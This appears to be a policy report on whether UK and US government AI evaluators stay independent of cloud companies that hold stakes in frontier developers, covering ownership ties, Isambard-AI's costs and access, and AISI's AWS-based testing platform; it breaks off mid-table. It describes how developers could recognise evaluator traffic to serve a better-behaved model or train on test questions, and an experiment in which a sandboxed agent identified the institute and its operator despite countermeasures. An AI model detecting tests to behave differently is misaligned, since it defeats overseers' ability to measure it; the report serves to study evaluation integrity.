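# Public computing power and the independence of government AI evaluators from cloud companies tied to AI developers

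## What government evaluators run, and whose computers they run it on

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Britain set up the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to test models. All three study models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

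The UK government made its case for evaluating AI models itself in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It said that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It wanted external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It also argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. The institute's early work was to cover four areas: help that a model could give to criminals or weapon-makers, wider harms to society, how easily an attacker can break a model's safeguards, and signs that a model might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

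Tests of this kind need compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. People in the field usually measure it in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI processor (GPU) running for one hour. A public body can buy machines, rent time on a cloud company's machines, or accept donated cloud time in the form of credits. Much of the rented and donated compute comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three are developer-aligned cloud providers, meaning companies that rent out computing power and also invest in, partner with or are themselves frontier developers. An evaluator can therefore be testing a company's model on machines that belong to one of that company's largest shareholders. How far publicly owned supercomputers such as Britain's Isambard-AI can solve this problem depends on which part of a test they can take over.

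### One test, four layers

To test whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help, an evaluator writes the task as a program, with a description of the target, a list of tools the model may use and a rule for scoring the outcome. The program sends the description to the model as text, and the model replies in text, perhaps with a command that scans the network for open connections. The program runs that command in a sandbox, a sealed-off set of virtual computers where an attack can do no damage, and returns the output to the model, which proposes its next command. A long task can repeat this exchange hundreds of times. The program logs every step and scores the outcome. Because a model seldom answers the same way twice, the evaluator repeats the whole run many times before trusting the results.

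An evaluation depends on four layers of technology, which can belong to four different organisations. The top layer is the model under test, which consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The second layer is the evaluator's platform, made up of the test code, the sandboxes and the logs. The third is the processors that do the inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. The bottom layer is the chips as a manufacturer's product, with the drivers, firmware and programming libraries that make them usable.

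The platform can run mostly on ordinary servers and storage, while inference on a large model takes many GPUs at once, and the two sets of machines often have different owners. AISI keeps the two apart in its Engineering Playbook, a published guide to its testing set-up. One component manages and audits the calls that researchers make to outside model providers, and another supplies supercomputer-scale inference for models that an evaluator hosts itself.

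The separation also determines what each supplier might learn. The platform's host stores the questions, logs and scores for every model the evaluator has tested, though encryption and contract terms may stop it from reading them. The inference provider receives the prompts and produces the answers only for the model it serves, and it doesn't need the scoring rule. A chipmaker normally sees none of this after delivering the machine. Its leverage works more slowly, through the owner's need for software updates, spare parts and eventually a replacement.

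### Why a closed model stays on machines its developer chose

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders normally reach the model only through an online service. Developers guard the weights because a rival with a copy could sell the same product without paying for the training, and a thief could strip out the safeguards. As a result, the developer chooses the computers on which an evaluator tests the model. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, runs on computing capacity that Anthropic has arranged or in a partner's cloud. One partner, Amazon, sells Claude to its business customers through a platform called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026).

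The machines used for a test can also change without the evaluator's involvement. In October 2025 Microsoft stated, in an announcement reposted by invest24, that its Azure cloud would keep exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs call OpenAI's models. By April 2026 the two companies had changed their contract to let OpenAI also work with Amazon's cloud, AWS, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Where a government's test prompts end up therefore seems to be a by-product of commercial deals between a developer and its cloud providers.

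An evaluator could move its platform, including the sandboxes and logs, to a public supercomputer, which would remove one cloud company from the process. But the prompts would still go to the developer's machines, where the developer could read them.

Evaluators often need more than ordinary access from the developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to design a weapon, evaluators learn little about whether it could, so they need these versions to test its capabilities. Only the developer can supply them for a closed model.

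Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on any suitable machine, such as a national supercomputer, a university cluster or a rented server. An evaluator can test the model, and retrain it to remove its safeguards, without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer cannot withdraw or update the downloaded copy. But the evaluator has to find and pay for the GPUs itself, so publicly owned hardware is most useful for testing these models.

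An evaluator that tests open-weight models may still depend on a cloud company. According to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Azure catalogue has more than 11,000 models, with DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral among the suppliers, so an evaluator could easily test an open-weight model on a developer-aligned provider's machines. Open weights remove the dependence on the developer, but the evaluator also needs its own hardware to remove the dependence on the cloud company. It would still depend on the chipmaker. The remaining option is for a developer to install closed weights on a government's machine, which requires the developer's consent even if the government owns the machine.

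### Who owns what in late 2026

The final prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation on 19 November 2026 disclosed the stakes that two cloud companies hold in it. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that it could convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but it may convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the flotation.

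These shares give their holders a financial stake in Anthropic but not control of it, so Amazon cannot use its shareholding to instruct the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the company's strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that has no vote except where the law requires one. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the board.

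Larger sums go from Anthropic to its cloud suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend into the 2030s: Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it; the Microsoft contract also lets it drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Some of the suppliers' investment in Anthropic depends on this trade. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of Google's funding is tied to revenue targets and some of Amazon's to units of computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets.

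The figures for OpenAI are less precise. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

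Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is probably somewhat below the usual figure of 27%. Microsoft gave that figure in October 2025, and Game Industry Library repeats it from Microsoft's filing for the end of that year. CentrumXP gives the same percentage, at the same $135 billion value, from the filing for the financial year 2026. But the February round created many new shares. Unless Microsoft bought some of them, adding $110 billion of new money to a company valued at $730 billion would have cut its stake from 27% to about 23.5%. The further $11 billion that Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported in November would reduce each holding by less than 1% of its size. Microsoft's income from OpenAI is more certain. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026,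 about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic. According to the *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft first committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025. Both companies also took part in the $26 billion private share sale alongside the flotation.

| Company | Tie to Anthropic | Tie to OpenAI | Models of its own | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
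| Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting; Anthropic must spend at least $110.0bn on its cloud by April 2036 | $50bn invested, for roughly 5% | Nova | Lichtenberg; Sean; Insider Monkey |
| Google | 13.4%, non-voting; at least $121.3bn of cloud spending by July 2033 | No stake reported | Gemini | Lichtenberg; Sean |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn committed in 2025, and a part in the 2026 private sale; at least $44.9bn of cloud spending by June 2033 | 27% as last stated, probably less now; OpenAI has committed to $250bn of Azure services | MAI-1 | *Anthropic IPO Preview*; Lichtenberg; Sean; CentrumXP; Microsoft |
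| Nvidia | Up to $10bn committed in 2025, and a part in the 2026 private sale | $30bn announced in February 2026 | Nemotron | *Anthropic IPO Preview*; Lichtenberg; OpenAI |

The column of own models bears directly on government testing. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that Microsoft, along with Google DeepMind and xAI, had signed an agreement with CAISI as a developer whose models CAISI would examine. Microsoft is thus a cloud provider, a large shareholder in OpenAI, a smaller investor in Anthropic and a developer subject to evaluation.

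An evaluator cannot escape these ties by moving its account from one of the three big clouds to another. An evaluator that left Amazon for Google to test Claude independently would move from a company that owns 14.6% of Anthropic to one that owns 13.4%. Microsoft has less money in Anthropic and far more in OpenAI. Anthropic also sells through the clouds' marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that the marketplaces bill the customers, collect the payments and pass on what is left after fees. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

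### Five ways a supplier could matter

A supplier's financial tie to an AI developer becomes a problem for an evaluator only if the supplier can act on it. The supplier can do so in five ways: by withdrawing service, observing tests, setting prices or giving gifts, rationing capacity, and making it hard for the evaluator to leave.

The bluntest way a company could interfere with an evaluator is to withdraw access. A cloud company could close the account on which the testing platform runs, which would stop all testing until the evaluator rebuilt elsewhere. A developer could cut off access to its model, which would stop only the tests of that model. Owning the hardware guards against the loss of a cloud account, but it helps against a developer's refusal only if the model is open-weight, or if the weights are already on the evaluator's machine and the developer cannot disable them.

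Observation is harder to notice and perhaps more damaging. A developer that knew the test questions could train its next model on them, and the scores would then measure memory. One that recognised an evaluator's traffic could serve it a better-behaved version of the model. The developer of a closed model already handles the evaluator's prompts, so it could do either without a cloud company's help. The platform's host could also give it a view of the scoring rules and rival developers' results. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Lichtenberg reports, that cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that could inform their competing efforts. If one of their biggest customers has this concern, a small public body has reason to ask what its own supplier can see.

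A cloud supplier can strain an evaluator's budget by raising prices or declining to renew donated credits. Even if the supplier has no hostile motive, an evaluator that relies on free cloud time may plan its work to keep the donor happy. A discount or gift can also determine which cloud the evaluator chooses to build on.

Rationing is the risk with the best documented parallel. Anthropic warns its investors that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A public evaluator that spends a tiny fraction of Anthropic's $110 billion has much less bargaining power when GPUs are short. But it also needs far fewer of them, and a provider can find a few hundred more easily than a few hundred thousand. The risk is greatest in the days before a model's release, when a test delayed by two weeks may come too late to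 affect anything. An ordinary shortage would do the same harm. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

The difficulty of leaving a provider strengthens the other four. Anthropic is bound by contract to years of minimum payments, while an evaluator is more likely to bind itself through engineering. Its staff write the platform around one provider's storage, security and accounting services, its security officials approve that particular arrangement, and its logs accumulate there. After a few years, both sides know that the evaluator can't credibly threaten to move. An evaluator can limit this by building on portable, open-source parts. AISI has released a good deal of its code and offers the overall design for other organisations to copy.

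A cloud provider's ability to interfere with a government evaluator does not show whether any provider has done so, and motive does not settle the question either. Between January and September 2026 Amazon recorded a gain of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, and Lichtenberg traces most of that to Anthropic shares, so a damaging finding about Claude could cost Amazon money. But Amazon also owns part of OpenAI and sells its own Nova models, and a bad result for one developer may help another. Governments are large cloud customers, and a provider caught tampering with a state's safety tests would put that business at risk. The benefit of interfering is also limited, at least in Britain, where the founding paper gives the institute no responsibility for release decisions. For these reasons, deliberate sabotage seems unlikely to be worth the risk. They do less to rule out milder interference,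 such as giving an evaluator's jobs low priority or looking at its usage data, where a supplier would risk little and could offer an innocent explanation.

The accounts of Anthropic's filings by Lichtenberg, Sean and Rijo contain no instance of a cloud provider interfering with a government evaluation, and neither do the announcements by NIST and AISI. Their warnings are about what may happen. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Her comment was also about incentives. Interference would be unlikely to appear in any of these documents, because a prospectus covers risks to shareholders and a public agency has little reason to air a dispute with its supplier in a press release. Better evidence would come from the evaluators'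 cloud contracts, their records of refused or delayed capacity, and logs of who had opened their data. An evaluator would notice a cut-off or a long delay, but might not notice improper observation, since the supplier would hold many of the logs that could reveal it.

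## Isambard-AI: what the British state owns, what it costs and who gets to use it

Isambard-AI, on the edge of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful supercomputer and the country's main public alternative to rented cloud capacity for AI work. It is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives researchers, companies and public bodies free computing time. A British evaluator can use Isambard-AI's GPUs instead of renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but it then depends on a government department, a research funder and a university for access, and on two American companies for the hardware.

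### The machine and how Britain got it

According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in 1,362 nodes, which are individual computers with four chips each. Each GH200 combines a general-purpose processor with an H100-type GPU. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the system, including the fast network that lets thousands of chips work together on one training run.

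An evaluator running an open-weight model would need only a small part of Isambard-AI. The designers' paper, *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, April 2024), lists 384 gigabytes of fast GPU memory per node. A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in GPU memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 300 billion weights fits in a single node, and one with a trillion needs three or four nodes. Four nodes hold 16 chips, or 0.3% of the machine. Testing many copies at once, or retraining the model to remove its safeguards, would take more.

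Britain bought Isambard-AI unusually fast. The university proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs in July 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for the largest machine the site's five-megawatt power supply could support, and HPE won the contract that October. The designers expected the full system to be in production by the end of 2024, but it opened to users in August 2025, about 22 months after the contract. A cloud company with spare chips can supply them within days, so public hardware can help with an urgent test only if the state bought it years earlier.

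### Who pays, who runs it and who decides access

DSIT provided the money through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding. During 2026 responsibility for AIRR passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The university managed the purchase and operates the machine through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which has about 35 staff. Because the university received the money as a grant, it probably legally owns the hardware, and the government's control comes from the conditions of the grant.

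Williams and Alam's spring 2024 slides, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, summarise those conditions. UKRI manages eligibility and the allocation of time, and can decide which uses come first. A user needs approval from DSIT, UKRI, its facilities council or the university, and must accept the university's terms. A diagram of the allocation system lists AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, separately from the general research schemes.

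Everyone else applies through a shared website, AIRRPortal. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes. Startups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund have a fourth, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives their limit. The last column of the table converts each maximum into the number of chips it would keep running continuously.

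| Route | Open to | Maximum GPU-hours | Equivalent in chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | 10,000 over three months | 5 | Isambard |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | 20,000 over three months | 9 | Isambard |
| AI Open Access | Projects that fit the government's AI for Science priorities | 1,400,000 over six or twelve months | 160 for a year | Isambard |
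| Sovereign AI | Startups that the fund supports | 1,000,000 per company | 114 for a year | University of Bristol |

These routes would suit a government evaluator badly. Running a trillion-weight model on 16 chips for three months takes about 35,000 GPU-hours, more than Gateway or Rapid Access allows. AI Open Access is large enough, but AI security is not among its named fields, which include nuclear fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. It also has fixed deadlines, which an evaluator cannot match to a developer's release dates. In 2024, AI safety was one of the programme's priority missions. The public routes now focus more on science and economic growth, so AISI's separate access matters a good deal.

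Competition for computing time is growing. Six of the seven companies in the Sovereign AI fund's first group received time, including the drug and brain researchers Prima Mente and the coding company Cosine. If all six used their maximum allocation within a year, they would take about 13% of the machine's capacity for that year. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation that the government commissioned from the consultants London Economics. The consultants counted 414 university projects and found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period they studied, but warned that the Sovereign AI allocations were beginning to strain it.

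The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, published around the machine's first anniversary, describes stronger demand, with close to 4,000 users and more applications in every call than the university could accept. The university is already planning a successor, so it has an interest in showing high demand. But both accounts suggest that time is rationed on a public system too, as it might be on a rented one when the cloud company has other customers to serve. UKRI decides who waits, and AISI competes for time with cancer researchers and startups rather than with Anthropic.

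### What an hour costs

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware at over £200 million, including the data centre and its cooling and power equipment. With running costs, they expected a total of over £300 million across five to six years of service. If every chip worked without a break for five years, the machine would deliver

5,448 chips × 24 hours × 365 days × 5 years ≈ 239 million GPU-hours.

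Dividing £300 million by that total gives about £1.26 per GPU-hour. No supercomputer is fully used, because chips fail, engineers take nodes down for maintenance and jobs leave gaps between them. If users occupied 70% of the hours, the cost would rise to about £1.80. If the machine ran for a sixth year at the same total cost, the two figures would fall to £1.05 and £1.50. All four figures are minimums, because the designers put the cost at "over" £300 million.

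The 70% case is closer to what the operators want. In slides for a workshop of ExCALIBUR (2024), a British programme on supercomputer software, the Isambard team said it would put fast access ahead of total utilisation. Researchers can start work at once only if some chips are idle. This policy helps an evaluator with two weeks to test a new model, and the cost of the idle chips is part of the cost of quick access.

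Whether renting would cost less depends on the hourly price a cloud company would charge. DSIT's procurement notices for rented AIRR capacity give total budgets and no hourly rate, so they do not provide a direct comparison. The calculation can instead show how busy the public machine must be to beat any given price. An owner pays for all 239 million hours whether or not anyone uses them, while a renter can pay only for the hours used. Owning is cheaper when

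share of hours used > £1.26 ÷ rental price per GPU-hour.

For owning to cost no more than renting, the machine would have to be busy at least 63% of the time at a rental price of £2.00, about 50% at £2.50 and about 31% at £4.00. If a cloud company charged less than £1.26 for a similar chip, renting would be cheaper at any level of use. On this comparison, owning makes more sense for a national programme with thousands of users. A single evaluator that needs a few hundred chips for several weeks a year would struggle to keep its own machine busy enough and would do better with a share of a large one.

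The £300 million includes electricity and the support team, but probably not land, interest on the state's initial spending, or the cost of adapting an evaluator's software to a supercomputer. A cloud price usually includes the building, power and basic maintenance. Storage, moving data and expert help can cost extra. Cloud companies also offer discounts to customers who commit for years, but those customers pay for idle hours too.

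The age of the chips also makes the comparison harder. Bristol chose them in 2023 and expects to run them until about 2030. According to Salmon, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026. It fell because other owners had installed bigger machines. If a newer rented chip does the same work in a third of the time, it is worth renting at up to three times the hourly price. For an evaluator, cost per completed test would be a better measure than cost per GPU-hour, which doesn't account for how much work a chip does in an hour.

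Electricity is a small part of Isambard-AI's total cost. Computer Weekly cites a 2025 estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a 100-megawatt data centre in Britain costs about £226.5 million a year. At the same rate, Isambard-AI's five megawatts would cost about £11.3 million, or 24 pence per GPU-hour at full use. The state has already spent most of the rest. Running tests on chips that would otherwise be idle therefore costs the public very little, which makes it easier to repeat a test hundreds of times. Once the machine is full, the main drawback of each test is that it displaces other research.

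### How far ownership reaches

Ownership protects an evaluator best against a cloud company closing its account or raising prices. When the evaluator tests an open-weight model, its prompts and results can also stay on the university's machine. But the university's administrators have privileged access, and other users share the system, although the network hardware keeps each group's traffic separate. The workshop slides mention users with data marked OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three security levels. Tests that draw on secret intelligence would presumably need a different machine.

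Amazon had a small but important role in the original security design. Williams and Alam wrote in 2024 that the team managed administrators' accounts in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Administrators connected through an encrypted network link, and an AWS service then checked their identity. Ordinary users logged in separately through their own institutions. This arrangement would not have shown Amazon what ran on the GPUs, but if Amazon had suspended the team's AWS account, staff could have lost their normal way of managing the machine. Whoever controls an identity service can also, in principle, create a new administrator.

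It is unclear whether that design is still in use. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes a platform of mostly open-source software, some of which the university wrote and released. The university presents the platform as an alternative to relying on overseas clouds. The description lists tools for user logins and hardware management but doesn't cover how administrators prove their identity. An evaluator could find out by asking for a current diagram of the administrators' access route and a test of what happens when AWS is unavailable. If administrator access still depends on AWS, the university could remove that dependence by moving a few dozen accounts.

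The dependence on Nvidia is much harder to remove. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, says a GH200 costs about £25,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost £136 million, roughly 60% of the £225 million the university gives as the cost of the whole facility. The designers chose Nvidia because it had the most capable GPUs with mature software. That software now matters as much as the chips, since researchers write and tune their programs for it. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so buying the machine moved public money from one group of companies with a stake in frontier developers to another.

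Nvidia is still less of a concern for an evaluator than a cloud company is, because a chipmaker does not normally see the tests. The same is broadly true of HPE, which built the system. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argued that AI systems have "multiple points of exposure where foreign control affects UK operations". Owning Isambard-AI removes some of these points, and the remaining suppliers would take longer to affect a test.

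The university plans an inference service that would let many users send prompts to models on Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith has argued for this kind of national capacity because foreign companies can switch off access to their models. The service could protect users of open-weight models from that risk, but it could protect users of a closed model such as Claude only if the developer agreed to install the weights in Bristol.

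### AIRR turns to commercial clouds

Isambard-AI reduces reliance on cloud companies, but the government plans to rent capacity from them for AIRR, the wider programme. It wants AIRR to have twenty times its early-2025 capacity by 2030, using both public and rented machines. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) sets out a contract worth an estimated £214 million before tax, or £250 million with tax, from June 2026 to March 2029. One company would act as a broker. It would subcontract to a range of cloud providers, could add its own capacity, and would connect all of it to AIRRPortal. An earlier notice, DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), describes the requirement as a fixed base of capacity with the ability to add more GPUs on demand.

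If the broker paid £2.50 per GPU-hour and kept nothing, the whole £214 million would buy about 86 million hours, roughly half of what Isambard-AI would deliver in five years at 70% use. The rented chips would probably be newer, though. The contract appears to be late. Contracts Finder's *AIRR Programme Lead and Design* (2026), a government contract record from the end of April, describes the cloud procurement as still to come, and DSIT still described the service as a future addition at the end of July.

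The notices do not name the clouds that the broker would use, and they do not rule out Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Public bodies are among the intended users, so an evaluator that applied to AIRR for public computing time could be placed on the machines of a provider aligned with a developer. The broker's platform would hide some of the differences between clouds, which would make it easier to move between them. But the broker would also be an intermediary between the evaluator and the company that holds its data. An evaluator would want the subcontracts to specify who may read its logs, how much notice it gets before a suspension, and whether it can refuse a provider with a stake in the developer under test.

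In July 2026 the government began a small pilot that offered cloud credits to about 20 small and medium-sized companies, worth up to £400,000 each, or roughly £8 million in all. The *Cloud access call* (2026) gave applicants one week to apply and let them state which approved cloud provider they preferred. Only UK-registered businesses of that size could apply, which left out public bodies such as AISI. A public programme like this can reinforce companies' existing choice of provider, since a company that already uses one large cloud has good reason to ask for more time on it.

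### A mixed-chip machine from 2028

The government's largest planned addition to AIRR could reduce the dependence on Nvidia. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July call for organisations to host the machine, describes a £750 million supercomputer with several kinds of chip. A first phase using up to 10 megawatts would open in early 2028. The full service would follow in financial year 2029/30 and need 20 to 30 megawatts, at least four times Isambard-AI's supply. DSIT would keep control of the access policy, as it does now through UKRI.

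The budget includes up to £350 million for hardware from an established supplier, the data centre and related equipment. Another £150 million would buy new types of chip designed for inference, and a later £250 million would buy more specialised hardware. More than half of the money would go to chips outside the general-purpose core. In December 2026 the government awarded £146.8 million of this to three young British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

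Inference chips suit evaluators well, because testing a model mostly means running it many times. A second source of chips would also give the government more bargaining power with Nvidia. But developers of open-weight models usually prepare their software for Nvidia first, so an evaluator may have to wait for a version that works on new chips. It would also have to check that the model behaves the same way on them, since small differences in arithmetic can change its answers. A young supplier may fail or be bought, leaving the state with hardware that nobody supports. DSIT has kept an established supplier at the centre of the design, which limits that risk but probably preserves some of the old dependence.

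### What ministers can withdraw

In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced. About £800 million was for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million was for expanding AIRR. Labour said the Conservatives had never set the money aside, and Salmon describes a long dispute between the parties over this. Isambard-AI was already under construction and went ahead.

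The government reversed course within a year, restoring both projects in its July 2025 plan. A January press release from DSIT (2026) lists more than £2 billion for public computing, including over £1 billion for AIRR and up to £750 million for Edinburgh, which is a separate project from the mixed-chip machine with the same price. The delay took no GPUs away from existing users, but it set future users back about a year in a field where chips age quickly. It also showed that evaluators can rely much less on an announcement than on a signed contract.

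Technical delays could add to the political ones. The National Audit Office, the state's auditor, found in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that UKRI could get better value from its projects by dealing with over-optimism early. Isambard-AI opened about eight months later than its designers had hoped, even though they used prefabricated units and a site that already had power. The new machine has no host yet, needs several times as much electricity and will combine chips from suppliers with little experience of national services.

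A cloud company that withdrew from a contract with AISI would have to give notice and could face a claim for damages. But a government can cut the planned replacement for its own evaluator's machine in a single spending review. Isambard-AI is expected to last until 2030 or 2031. The next general election must take place by August 2029, before the mixed-chip machine is due to enter full service.

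## The UK AI Security Institute's testing platform on Amazon's cloud

AISI built its research platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026). Amazon is one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. AISI therefore does much of its daily work on the machines of a provider tied to an AI developer, even though Britain owns a national supercomputer. The benefit of leaving AWS would depend on which parts of a test run there and which already run elsewhere.

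### Five layers and the machines underneath

AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, divides the platform into five layers. AISI did not identify the hardware under each layer when it announced the Playbook, but other publications describe most of it.

| Layer | What it provides | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Software that sets tasks, runs them and scores the results | Any computer; AISI's researchers work on AWS |
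| Isolate | Sandboxes for code that might do harm | AWS, for at least some tests |
| Connect | A gateway to outside model providers | The gateway probably on AWS; the models on machines that developers choose |
| Run | The researcher's working machine, data and ordinary compute | AWS |
| Scale | Inference for the largest open-weight models | A supercomputer, probably Isambard-AI |

The Evaluate layer does not tie AISI to Amazon. It consists mainly of Inspect, the testing software that AISI released as open source in 2024, and a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, an independent AI testing organisation, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, another independent evaluator, built its own cloud platform on Inspect.

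The sandboxes are nearly as portable, since AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the same tools. AISI runs at least some of its sandboxes on AWS. In April 2026 it described an experiment with an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform. The Playbook recommends stronger containment for riskier work, so AISI may keep its most dangerous tests on separate machines.

The Connect layer records researchers' requests and passes them to model providers. The Ministry of Justice has documented a similar system, *AI Gateway*, which runs on an AWS cluster and stores its audit data in an Amazon database. Its administrators log in through a Microsoft service. If AISI built Connect the same way, Amazon's machines hold the record of what AISI has asked every developer's models.

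AISI would find the Run layer hardest to move. Its engineers defined the platform with AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which turns program code describing servers, networks and access permissions into instructions for AWS. To move to another cloud or a university machine room, AISI would have to write new definitions and have its security staff check them.

Only the Scale layer clearly needs a supercomputer. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions that AISI has worked on Isambard-AI, and Isambard's *Distributed vLLM Inference* explains how to run one large model across several nodes. AISI has therefore probably already replaced rented GPUs with public hardware for some of the largest open-weight models it runs.

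### What leaves the platform during a closed-model test

When AISI tests a closed model, it sends the task description, the list of tools and the output of every command to machines run by the developer or its cloud partner. The scoring code, the results for rival models and AISI's analysis stay on AWS.

The developer can still learn the answers to tasks, but only those its model solves. In a capture-the-flag task, a common type of hacking test, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. If it succeeds, that text appears in its output, which is on the developer's machines. The model also receives confirmation when it succeeds in AISI's cyber tests, so anyone reading the traffic would know which answer was right.

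Command output can also reveal who is running the test. The agent in the April experiment was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some research activities. When the model behind such an agent runs on outside machines, everything the agent reads in the sandbox is sent to them, so a developer could recognise a government test.

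A second developer may also receive test material. In AISI's study of token budgets, described below, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to two sets of written questions, including answers from Anthropic's models. A grader has to see the question, the answer and the marking criteria. This mattered little in the study because both sets of questions were public, but grading secret questions this way would expose them to a company otherwise uninvolved in the test. AISI could avoid this by grading with an open-weight model on Isambard-AI.

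How long the recipient keeps this data depends on AISI's access agreement. A developer has good reason to log requests for a while to investigate misuse, and a test that asks a model to attack a network looks like misuse. Its staff may then read the conversation as part of routine security work. AISI would want an agreement that limits how long the developer keeps test traffic, names the staff who may open it and forbids training on it. AISI can use the gateway's records to prove what it sent, but not to find out what happened to the data afterwards.

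If the institute reaches Claude through Bedrock, AWS's model service, Anthropic might see less, depending on the contract, but Amazon would run both the model and the platform that holds the scoring rules. Going directly to Anthropic would divide the material between Anthropic and Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic.

### How token budgets change measured ability

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often words or parts of words. Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use on each task to keep tests affordable. This limit used to make little difference because models soon got stuck. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed for hacking tasks since November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

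McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in other fields. The AISI-led team ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five existing benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the system reported after every submission whether the answer was right or how many marks it had earned, while in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. When the text a model was working from grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

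The table shows the average improvement when the team raised the budget above the level published tests normally use. Where published budgets vary, the team compared against the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
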